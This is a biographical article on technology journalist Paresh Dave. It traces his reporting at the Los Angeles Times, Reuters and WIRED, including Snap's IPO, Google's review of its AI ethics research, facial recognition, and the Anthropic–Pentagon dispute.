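# Paresh Dave: technology reporter at the Los Angeles Times, Reuters and WIRED

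## Education, student journalism and the Los Angeles Times, to 2017

Paresh Dave is an American journalist who reports on technology companies. He worked for the Los Angeles Times from May 2013 to September 2017 and for the news agency Reuters from 2017 to 2022. He has written for the magazine WIRED since January 2023.

A beat is the subject or set of companies that a reporter is assigned to cover. A reporter who keeps a beat for several years gets to know its executives, investors, former employees and court files, and many stories come from that knowledge. A byline names a story's author or authors. When it lists several people, it doesn't show who did which part of the work. An assertion by an executive, critic or plaintiff in one of Dave's news stories is that person's claim, not Dave's opinion.

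### San Diego, USC and Neon Tommy

Dave grew up in San Diego and graduated from the University of Southern California (USC), according to his Los Angeles Times author page. At USC he worked on Neon Tommy, a student-run news website sponsored by the university's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. Marc Cooper, the school's digital news director, founded the site, and J-Lab, a journalism center, described it as hands-on training in reporting and writing. The students covered politics, government, culture and sports, and published quickly. Bill Boyarsky, a longtime journalist who had taught at the school, explained the site's name in an admiring piece excerpted in USC Annenberg's *TruthDig article*. "Tommy" came from Tommy Trojan, a campus symbol, and "neon" was meant to evoke the newspaper films of the 1930s and 1940s.

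Dave's exact post there is unclear. A short biography on Trans-Missions, the website of a USC reporting class, credits him with shaping Neon Tommy's early years. Such pages exist partly to promote students, so the credit deserves a little caution. Diane Winston, who holds a chair in media and religion at Annenberg, taught the class, whose project was a set of stories on Ireland. The biography says Dave reported on politics, business and sports and had a passion for technology and baseball. By then he had published work with the Sacramento Bee, the San Francisco Chronicle, GlobalPost, IrishCentral, Southern California Public Radio and American Public Media. The biography calls this work "award-winning" but names no award.

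Dave was an intern in the Los Angeles office of "Marketplace", a radio program about business that American Public Media produced. Talking Biz News, a website that tracks business journalists' job changes, lists the internship and Neon Tommy as his experience before the Times.

### Courts, breaking news and e-sports

Before he became a full-time technology reporter at the Times, Dave covered the Los Angeles criminal courts, breaking national news ("national tragedies," in the paper's own summary) and the business of sports. He also covered cybersecurity. By the end of his time there, he was reporting on Los Angeles technology companies, many of them in the coastal strip that boosters call Silicon Beach. He focused on where technology and entertainment meet, in digital media, video games and e-sports (organized video game competition).

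These assignments overlapped. In August 2013, three months after he arrived, Dave was already writing about e-sports in the Los Angeles Times' *Online game League of Legends star gets U.S. visa as pro athlete* (2013). The player was Danny Le, a 20-year-old from Edmonton, Canada, who competed as Shiphtur. In League of Legends, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The professional league required all five teammates to compete in the same room, and Le's team was in Riverside, California. American officials turned him back at the border because a foreign player could enter as a business visitor and take home prize money but could not draw a salary.

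Engadget's *Pro League of Legends players are professional athletes, says US government* (2013) had reported the players' recognition as athletes almost four weeks before Dave explained how the lawyers had secured it. Riot Games, the Santa Monica company behind the game, went to an immigration attorney, Jeptha Evans, who proposed the P-1A visa, which foreign baseball players use. To qualify, Evans and Riot had to show that the competition met the government's benchmarks for a major sports league. They cited its clear rules and its field of at least six teams with combined revenues above $10 million. The government approved Le's visa on May 29, and players from Argentina and Armenia, among others, got theirs afterward.

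Dave interviewed Le, a Riot vice president and outside analysts, one of whom doubted that the public would soon stop thinking of the whole thing as a children's pastime. He also put the question to the immigration agency, whose spokesman would not discuss e-sports as a category and said only that the agency looked at each petition "on a case-by-case basis". That answer turned out to matter. Brannon, in *Are You Not Entertained?*, a 2018 article in the Arizona Law Review, opened with Le's visa, cited Dave for it and used the spokesman's words to introduce an argument that athlete visas were still an unreliable route for players. In 2016 the agency had refused one to a leading player of a different game, partly on the ground that the game was not a legitimate sport, though he later received it. (Brannon has Le arriving from Sweden, which is a slip; Dave had him coming from Edmonton.)

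E-sports soon attracted richer people. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why L.A. tech, media and financial executives are buying an eSports team*, Dave reported that a group of local executives had bought a League of Legends franchise called Team 8 and would rename it Immortals. The buyers included an executive of the film studio Lionsgate, a co-owner of the Memphis Grizzlies basketball team and the venture capital arm of the rock band Linkin Park. They did not disclose the price, but Dave cited people with knowledge of the industry who said that most franchises were worth a few million dollars. He also noted that the business faced ownership scandals and worries about the treatment of players as the money came in. Clinton Foy, who put the group together, was a partner at Crosscut Ventures, a Los Angeles investment firm. Dave later interviewed another Crosscut partner for the largest story he covered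 at the paper.

### Snap goes public

That story was the initial public offering, or IPO, of Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. In an IPO, a private company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares begin trading on a stock exchange. When Snap filed its papers on February 2, 2017, Dave explained the consequences for general readers of the Los Angeles Times (2017). The company gets a lot of cash and a better reputation, but has to disclose its results. Employees paid partly in stock may begin to sell it. Dave wrote that hundreds of Snap employees could become millionaires within the year, which might push up the market for homes and cars on Los Angeles's Westside.

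Dave was one of four reporters who covered Snap's first day of trading, March 2, for the Los Angeles Times (2017). Snap had moved into a house on the Venice boardwalk in January 2013, having preferred Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to the newspaper's *Snapchat* timeline. It sold shares at $17 each and raised $3.4 billion, the most of any Los Angeles IPO. Only two California companies, Facebook and Visa, had raised more. The stock opened at $24, up 41 percent, valuing Snap at more than $33 billion. The team also reported the main complaint against the sale, which was that the new shares carried no votes. No company had tried this before in an IPO. The California teachers' pension fund was among the investors who objected that owners should have some say over mergers and the choice of directors.

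Two days before trading in Snap began, Dave and his colleague David Pierson published a profile of its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, in the Los Angeles Times, titled *There’s one part of Snapchat that Facebook can’t copy* (2017). Investors worried that Facebook, which had offered $3 billion for Snapchat four years earlier and been refused, was copying the app's features one after another. Facebook had about ten times as many users and a hundred times the revenue. Snap responded to these worries by pointing to Spiegel, then 26, who would keep control after the IPO through the company's share structure.

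Spiegel declined to comment, so the two reporters drew on other sources. His parents' divorce file included a story about him pressing his father for a BMW. Emails that hackers had taken from Sony, whose entertainment chief sat on Snap's board, showed how he talked about business in private. A former Taco Bell marketing manager recalled asking for a way to message all of the chain's 5,000 followers at once, because an intern had to tap each name by hand. Spiegel refused because he thought a "select all" button would invite spam, and instead introduced public video diaries that vanished after 24 hours. This anecdote explains his judgment better than the praise around it does. Several of the admirers had a stake in the company, including its first investor and the head of a media group that partnered with it. The skepticism came mostly from financial analysts, who doubted that Snap could stay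 ahead of Facebook without growing beyond its young audience.

Tribune Content Agency syndicated the profile, and the website Phys.org republished it under licence, with the original byline, as Dave and Pierson's *Can Snapchat visionary keep the app cool?* (2017). The text is nearly the same, with small changes for readers who do not know Southern California. The "Venice tech company" became a Los Angeles one, and "the Coachella set", a reference to the desert music festival, became "the younger set".

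The money's effect on the city was harder to report because it had not happened yet. In USC's *Snap at $17B*, a USC expert called the IPO a landmark for Los Angeles but thought the real question was whether it would produce another generation of start-ups. Griffith (2017), in the Fortune column *Snap’s IPO Will Be Great for L.A.’s Tech Scene*, expected a boon for the city's technology companies, though not for its investors. Dave covered the subject in the Los Angeles Times' *What Snapchat maker’s IPO means for the Los Angeles tech scene* (2017), published the day after trading began.

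Dave looked for precedents and interviewed people who had lived through them. Employees of Google and PayPal had left after a windfall to start what became Twitter and YouTube, and in Los Angeles the sale of Myspace in 2005 had led to a cluster of new companies. Several venture capitalists told Dave that between them they knew about 20 people at Snap with a growing interest in starting a business or an investment fund. But he also reported that more than half of Snap's staff had joined in the previous 18 months or so, and that most of their stock would not arrive until their third and fourth years. One serial founder guessed that the departures would come in about three years. Most of the people in the article founded or financed start-ups for a living, so their optimism needs some discounting. The timing of the stock is firmer evidence, and it suggests that new companies would be slow to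 appear.

The coverage earned the Los Angeles Times an honorable mention in the Best in Business awards, given annually by SABEW, the association of American business journalists. SABEW's *2017 Best in Business Honorees* lists "Snap IPO" in the technology category for large newsrooms and credits David Pierson, James Rufus Koren, Paresh Dave, Joe Fox and Ben Muessig. The New York Times won the category with "Inside Uber", by Mike Isaac. The Los Angeles Times won five of the large-newsroom categories outright that year, but Dave's name appears nowhere else on the list.

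### Dollar Shave Club and the last weeks at the Times

Snap was the city's big success that spring. At the end of August, Dave reported on problems at another successful local start-up in the Los Angeles Times story *Dollar Shave Club succeeded with razors, but the rest of the bathroom* (2017). Dollar Shave Club sold razor blades by mail for as little as $1 a month. The consumer goods company Unilever had bought it a year earlier for $1 billion, the highest price anyone had paid for a start-up in Los Angeles County, because it believed the customers would go on to buy hair gel, body wash and many other products. Dave found that most of them had not, and that the staff were unhappy. More than 60 employees, including several vice presidents and directors, had left or lost their jobs in a year, though the company had hired enough people to grow by 105 employees overall.

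The article is fairly typical of how he worked by this time. His reporting started with two people who knew the company but had no permission to talk about it. They told him that the early results were underwhelming and that the hope had been to raise average monthly revenue per customer from about $5.50 to about $12. Dave then interviewed the founder and chief executive, Michael Dubin, at the company's office in Marina del Rey, and read filings in which Unilever, the parent company, called the unit's growth strong.

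Dubin conceded Dave's central finding on the record, saying of the products other than razors that the business "is not where we want it to be". The revenue figures came only from the two unnamed sources, and the company disputed them, which Dave reported in the next sentence. The evidence on razors was mixed. The sources said that growth had slowed as rivals such as Gillette cut prices, while the company said that its share of the market, counted in units, had risen by three percentage points to 27 percent.

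In his last weeks at the paper, Dave otherwise wrote mostly quick news stories. He covered reports that Uber was cooperating with a Justice Department inquiry into bribery abroad, and the video streaming company Roku's filing for an IPO. His story *Credit giant Equifax says Social Security numbers, birth dates of 143 million* ran on September 7, the day Equifax, one of the three major American credit reporting firms, announced that intruders had reached this information for up to 143 million people. Stories like this one leave a reporter little room to use his own sources. Dave left the Times that month, after Reuters hired him to cover Google.

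## Reuters: Google, AI research and surveillance, 2017 to 2022

At Reuters, Dave covered Alphabet, including Google, YouTube and the self-driving car company Waymo, according to a Talking Biz News report on his hiring. He worked from the San Francisco Bay Area. He also covered other technology news, including the industry's use of artificial intelligence (AI), according to his biography in the Maynard Institute's *2022 Maynard 200 Fellows* (2022).

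Reuters syndicates its stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, so many people read Dave's work in these years without visiting the Reuters site. Each client picks the stories that suit its readers. The trade publication Insurance Journal took stories on robotaxi permits and lawsuits, while the Australian site iTnews ran many on cloud computing and privacy. The list of his stories in The Japan Times starts in October 2017, with an Indian taxi company's legal challenge to Uber, and ends in November 2022, with employees leaving Twitter after an ultimatum from Elon Musk. It also includes a report on a storm that threatened the surfing and softball at the Tokyo Olympics.

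VOA Learning English retold one of Dave's best-known stories in simple English for learners, under the title *Google Sought Greater Control over Research Writings*. The adapter added a glossary, with an entry for "censorship", and credited Dave and his co-author.

In 2018 Dave reported on YouTube's plan to show text from Wikipedia beside conspiracy videos. Later that year he covered an open letter in which more than 200 Google employees demanded that the company stop work on a censored search engine for China. During the pandemic he wrote about contact-tracing apps and about cameras that used AI to check social distancing. He often covered public disputes between Google's staff and managers, and the open letter was an early example. At the end of 2020 the company's AI researchers became involved in these disputes.

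### Google's review of its own scientists

Timnit Gebru, known for research on bias in facial analysis, and Margaret Mitchell led a Google AI ethics team of about a dozen people. Google told Gebru to retract a paper she had written with colleagues on the harms of software that mimics human language. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her for questioning the order, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

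In *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*, Dastin and Dave (2020) described an internal document in which members of Gebru's team called for a vice president to be removed from their management chain. The team members also wanted an explanation of her dismissal and more openness about how Google reviewed papers. Google did not immediately respond. Reuters noted that Bloomberg had reported the demands first.

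The next week Dave and Dastin reported in an exclusive that Google had added a review for research on "sensitive topics". Scientists had to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they studied certain subjects. Internal webpages listed dozens of these, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Three current employees said the policy had begun in June. Eight current and former employees said it supplemented the standard review, which looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets.

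Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One paper dealt with systems that recommend content, such as those YouTube uses. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published version described the systems as able to promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and no longer mentioned YouTube.

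Reviewers of the second paper wanted a softer reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third showed that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers cut a discussion of the legal risks after exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers.

The evidence was stronger for some claims than for others. Reuters had a draft of the recommendation paper to compare with the published text, and someone had read the manager's correspondence aloud to the reporters. The account of the Translate paper came from one unnamed source. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review, so the story did not explain her departure. Google declined to comment, but Jeff Dean, its senior vice president in charge of research, had said earlier that month that the company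 supported work on AI ethics and was improving its review of papers.

Mitchell had criticized the policy on the record in that story, warning of "a serious problem of censorship". Google fired her on February 19, 2021. She had already lost access to her corporate email after a search that, according to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), was for evidence to support Gebru's complaint of discrimination. Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, and did not cite the interview as a reason for firing her. The Business Standard ran the Reuters account of the firing without a byline, as *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, so that version does not show whether Dave contributed.

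Dave and Dastin then obtained an hour-long recording of a staff meeting, and two sources confirmed its content. Their Reuters story, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, reported that executives had promised to change the review process before July. Teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean, who ran the division, told the staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. His remarks confirmed the December story's central claim that the review existed.

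The same story cited an email in which Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the third paper, told hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said they had edited the paper thoroughly because they had found some legal terms used inaccurately. That explanation fits the removal of the word "breach", which Carlini also mentioned, better than the change from "dangers" to "risks".

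The meeting did not settle the argument over Gebru's paper. Dean complained that it cited environmental data wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred and ignored Google's efforts to cut emissions. In comments to Reuters, Gebru defended the citation. Google had meanwhile put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as bias in algorithms, and was hiring consultants to assess racial equity in the AI organization.

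### Samy Bengio resigns

Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager, wrote on Facebook in December that he was stunned the company had removed her without consulting him. He resigned on April 6, 2021. Bloomberg, which had obtained his email to the staff, again reported the news first, in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021).

Dave and Dastin saw the email too, and Google confirmed it. Bengio, who had spent about 14 years at the company, wrote that he was leaving for "other exciting opportunities" and did not mention the firings. People familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, said the firings had influenced his decision. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* also reported that Google had recently moved oversight of the ethics team from Bengio to Croak. Bengio did not respond to requests for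 comment. Apple hired him a month later, according to a Reuters report listed by NDTV.

### The chip-design paper

The next dispute was about whether a celebrated result was correct. In June 2021 Nature published a paper by a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie on floorplanning, the step in chip design that decides where the main components go. The team wrote that its AI did this faster and better than a human expert. In March 2022 someone anonymously posted "Stronger Baselines", a draft by other Google employees. "Stronger Baselines" found that two methods based on simpler software outperformed the AI, one on a well-known test and the other on Google's own scoring.

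The New York Times first reported, on May 2, 2022, that Google had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a leading figure behind the second paper. Dave's story ran in the Inquirer the next day as *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). It credited the Times and focused largely on the scientific question. Two Google workers confirmed to Reuters that the leaked draft was authentic. Patrick Madden, a chip-design specialist at Binghamton University who had read both papers, told Dave that he had never before seen a paper in the field without a good point of comparison. He likened a standard benchmark to giving everyone the same jigsaw puzzle. Peer reviewers' notes showed that at least one reviewer had asked Google for benchmark results, which Madden said Google never provided.

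Google replied that a human expert was the more relevant comparison and that software licences had prevented it from mentioning tests. It said it had refused to publish "Stronger Baselines" because the draft fell short of its standards. Ghahramani, by then a vice president, had written on Twitter that others had independently replicated the Nature work and that Google used it in production. The company would not say why it had fired Chatterjee. Goldie told the Times that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied this and said Chatterjee had not leaked the draft.

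Madden's objection is strong, because nobody else can repeat a comparison with an unnamed expert. But it does not show that the method failed, and "Stronger Baselines" had not passed peer review either.

Chatterjee sued Google on May 6, four days after the news of his firing. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he described himself as a whistleblower and alleged that the company had made fraudulent statements about the research. By October 2023, Nature had attached a caution to the paper (AIwire, 2023). Google had released code in January 2022 that it said reproduced the method. Communications of the ACM later covered an outside group's attempt to assess it.

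### Facial recognition

Between 2019 and 2021, about two dozen American state and local governments restricted facial recognition, often because studies had found it less accurate for Black people. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that the trend had begun to reverse. Virginia was about to drop its ban on local police use after a year. In New Orleans, where homicide reports had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two, the police wanted the city council to repeal the city's ban.

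Dave gave lobbying as an explanation alongside crime. A Virginia state senator said the companies had little input into the original ban and came prepared the second time. The resulting law let police use any tool that was at least 98 percent accurate on a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups. It barred real-time surveillance and the use of a face match as probable cause for a warrant. An industry lobbyist called these the strictest rules in the country. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the push for the earlier ban, thought the companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere.

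Dave reported conflicting evidence on accuracy. Federal researchers had found large improvements across the industry, and tests by the Department of Homeland Security had found little difference by skin tone or gender. But the agency that oversees federal contractors reported that the major tools it tested disproportionately failed to match African Americans, and it did not answer Dave's requests for details of the tests. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told him that checking the algorithm was like trying to solve police brutality by making sure that the gun wasn't racist.

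The trend he described continued. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* later reported that New Orleans had allowed limited police use of facial recognition and that California's senate had failed to make the state's temporary ban permanent.

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, matches faces against photographs it has collected from social media. In March 2022 The Japan Times carried a story by Dave about Ukraine's free access to the system during the war with Russia. Possible uses included checking people at checkpoints. Ukraine's border guard service later said the software had helped it identify more than 10,000 people, including Russian soldiers, according to Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals*. The figure comes from a satisfied user, followed a visit by Clearview's chief executive, and does not show how many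 matches were wrong.

### People who thought their chatbot was alive

In June 2022 Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he said publicly that LaMDA, an experimental Google chatbot, was a self-aware person. Most experts rejected the idea. In *It's alive! How belief in AI sentience is becoming a problem*, Dave (2022) looked for the same belief among ordinary users.

He found it at Replika, a San Francisco start-up with about a million active users, which offered customers a personalized online companion. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told him the company received a handful of messages almost every day from people who thought their companion was sentient. She compared their belief to a belief in ghosts and did not consider them deluded. She had recently spent half an hour with a man who felt his Replika was suffering from emotional trauma, and had told him it was "just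 an algorithm".

Kuyda was the only source for how common the belief was, and her business depended on people's attachment to the product. She said the company measured whether users were happy after a chat, not how long they stayed. Lemoine saw little harm in any of it. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs a research center on the future of the mind, worried about people falling in love with a machine that felt nothing. She also thought Google should not be the one to decide whether an AI was conscious.

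### Caste at technology companies

In August 2022 Dave reported how other technology companies had responded to a caste discrimination lawsuit against Cisco, the networking company. Caste is an inherited social rank in South Asia, and American discrimination law does not explicitly mention it. California's employment regulator had sued Cisco in June 2020 on behalf of an engineer from a low caste, who accused two higher-caste bosses of holding back his career. Cisco denied the accusation. The case affected an industry that employs hundreds of thousands of workers from India.

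Dave was the first to report, in a Reuters story based on Apple's internal conduct policy, that the company had added caste to the policy's list of categories some time after September 2020. Apple confirmed the change, and IBM had made a similar one. Amazon, Dell, Meta, Microsoft and Google did not mention caste in their main global policies, though all of them told Reuters that they did not tolerate caste prejudice. More than 1,600 Google workers had signed a petition asking for an explicit rule. Google answered that its bans on discrimination by ancestry and national origin already covered caste.

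Reuters also spoke to about two dozen Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, who worked in American technology. They said colleagues had worked out their caste from a surname, hometown or diet, then passed them over for jobs and promotions. All of them asked for anonymity, and Reuters could not verify their accounts. The story's comparison of policies is therefore more reliable than these accounts, but it doesn't measure how much discrimination there was or whether Apple's rule reduced it. Apple would not say whether anyone had complained under the rule.

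### A $400 billion figure without a source

The contractor ID.me checks the identity of people who apply for government benefits, partly by comparing a selfie with an identity document. In June 2021 its chief executive, Blake Hall, said that fraudsters had taken more than $400 billion in pandemic unemployment aid, as much as half the total. On November 17, 2022, two House committees reported that the company could not show how it calculated the number, and Dave covered the finding the same day.

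Dave presented the story as a report on the committees' investigation, and noted that Democrats led both committees and that ID.me had no immediate comment. He wrote that ID.me's claim was three to ten times higher than government estimates. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022) gives the underlying figures. The Labor Department's inspector general had identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud, and had separately estimated all potentially improper payments at $163 billion. ID.me had pointed the committees to a Heritage Foundation estimate of $357 billion, which cited ID.me's own number.

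The committees also accused the company of making the claim in an apparent attempt to win business. Dave left out that accusation and quoted only one chairwoman's concern about inaccurate information from a company bidding for contracts. Hall later objected to the accusation on LinkedIn, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Between 10 and 15 percent of applicants could not get through the automated check and had to prove their identity to an employee by video. The average wait for a video call reached more than four hours in 14 states.

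### Robotaxis and shared bylines

Dave's reporting on Waymo was mostly about permission to operate. In May 2021 Hyunjoo Jin and Dave reported that Waymo and General Motors' Cruise had applied to charge for autonomous rides in San Francisco. That September the two companies received California's first permits for autonomous passenger rides. San Francisco's transit operator opposed Cruise's application to charge, citing safety, but in June 2022 Cruise won the state's first permit to carry paying passengers in driverless cars.

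Jin was his most frequent co-author on self-driving cars, sometimes with Jane Lanhee Lee. Jeffrey Dastin shared at least five bylines with him between December 2020 and September 2021. Four were on the disputes over Google's researchers, and the last was on how ethics panels at large technology companies were holding back some uses of AI. Diane Bartz worked with him on the states' antitrust case against Google, and Foo Yun Chee on European regulators' questions about Microsoft's cloud business, a story in the iTnews list.

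### The Maynard 200 fellowship

In May 2022 the Maynard Institute (2022), a nonprofit that works for diversity in American newsrooms, named Dave one of 57 fellows in Maynard 200, its training program for journalists of color. He was one of 15 people in the investigative storytelling group. The program consisted of two weeks of in-person classes at USC Annenberg, online seminars over the summer and a year with a mentor. According to his fellowship biography, Dave had spent nearly all of his time as a student at Annenberg managing Neon Tommy.

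Dave covered Google, and the Google News Initiative was one of the program's funders. The institute planned for the mentoring to last until October 2023, by which time Dave had moved to WIRED.

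## WIRED: large technology companies and the AI industry, since 2023

WIRED hired Dave from Reuters as a senior writer in January 2023. *Wired hires Dave as a senior writer covering big tech* (Roush, 2023) describes his new beat as "big tech", which is wider than his Reuters beat, Alphabet. He was still a senior writer at WIRED on May 29, 2026, according to episode notes from the public radio program Marketplace. By then he was covering AI companies' court cases and stock market listings.

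### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In March 2026 Dave covered Anthropic's court filings about what its dispute with the US Defense Department could cost it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

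The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its work with military contractors, and the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The government also canceled a $200 million contract, according to *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026), a Fortune opinion column that criticized the decision.

Anthropic sued the department and 16 other federal agencies in San Francisco on March 9. It asked the court to promptly preserve the status quo until the case ended, Dworetzky reported for the news site Local News Matters. The company said it could lose billions of dollars through an "unprecedented campaign of retaliation", according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*.

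That is at least ten times the value of the canceled contract, so most of the expected loss had to come from elsewhere. Dworetzky wrote that the label threatened Anthropic's relationships with customers as well as its government contracts. But the company made this forecast while seeking urgent help from a judge, so it had a reason to estimate high.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*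 (2026).

### Radio appearances

Dave has been a guest several times on "Marketplace Tech", mostly in its review of the week's news. The short weekday program comes from the broadcaster where he was once an intern. According to Marketplace, in late 2023 he discussed AI-generated political ads, the office-sharing company WeWork and YouTube's efforts to stop ad blockers, and an episode in early July 2025 covered the failure of a proposed ban on AI regulation and Amazon's millionth robot. The episode notes don't quote Dave, so they don't show what he thinks about AI.

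In May 2026 Dave went on Marketplace to explain the core of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Dave had been attending the trial in federal court in Northern California. According to Musk's complaint, he and Altman planned in 2015 to create a nonprofit laboratory that would develop artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity and make its technology open source. He accused the defendants of abandoning those principles for profit.

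His other subject on the program that spring was the IPO of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI division, xAI. On April 3 he discussed reports that SpaceX had filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing could put it on track to go public in June at a value of more than $2 trillion, according to Marketplace. That would be about sixty times Snap's value when its shares began trading in 2017, an IPO Dave had covered in Los Angeles. He returned on May 29, the week after SpaceX published its prospectus. OpenAI and Anthropic were also expected to go public soon.
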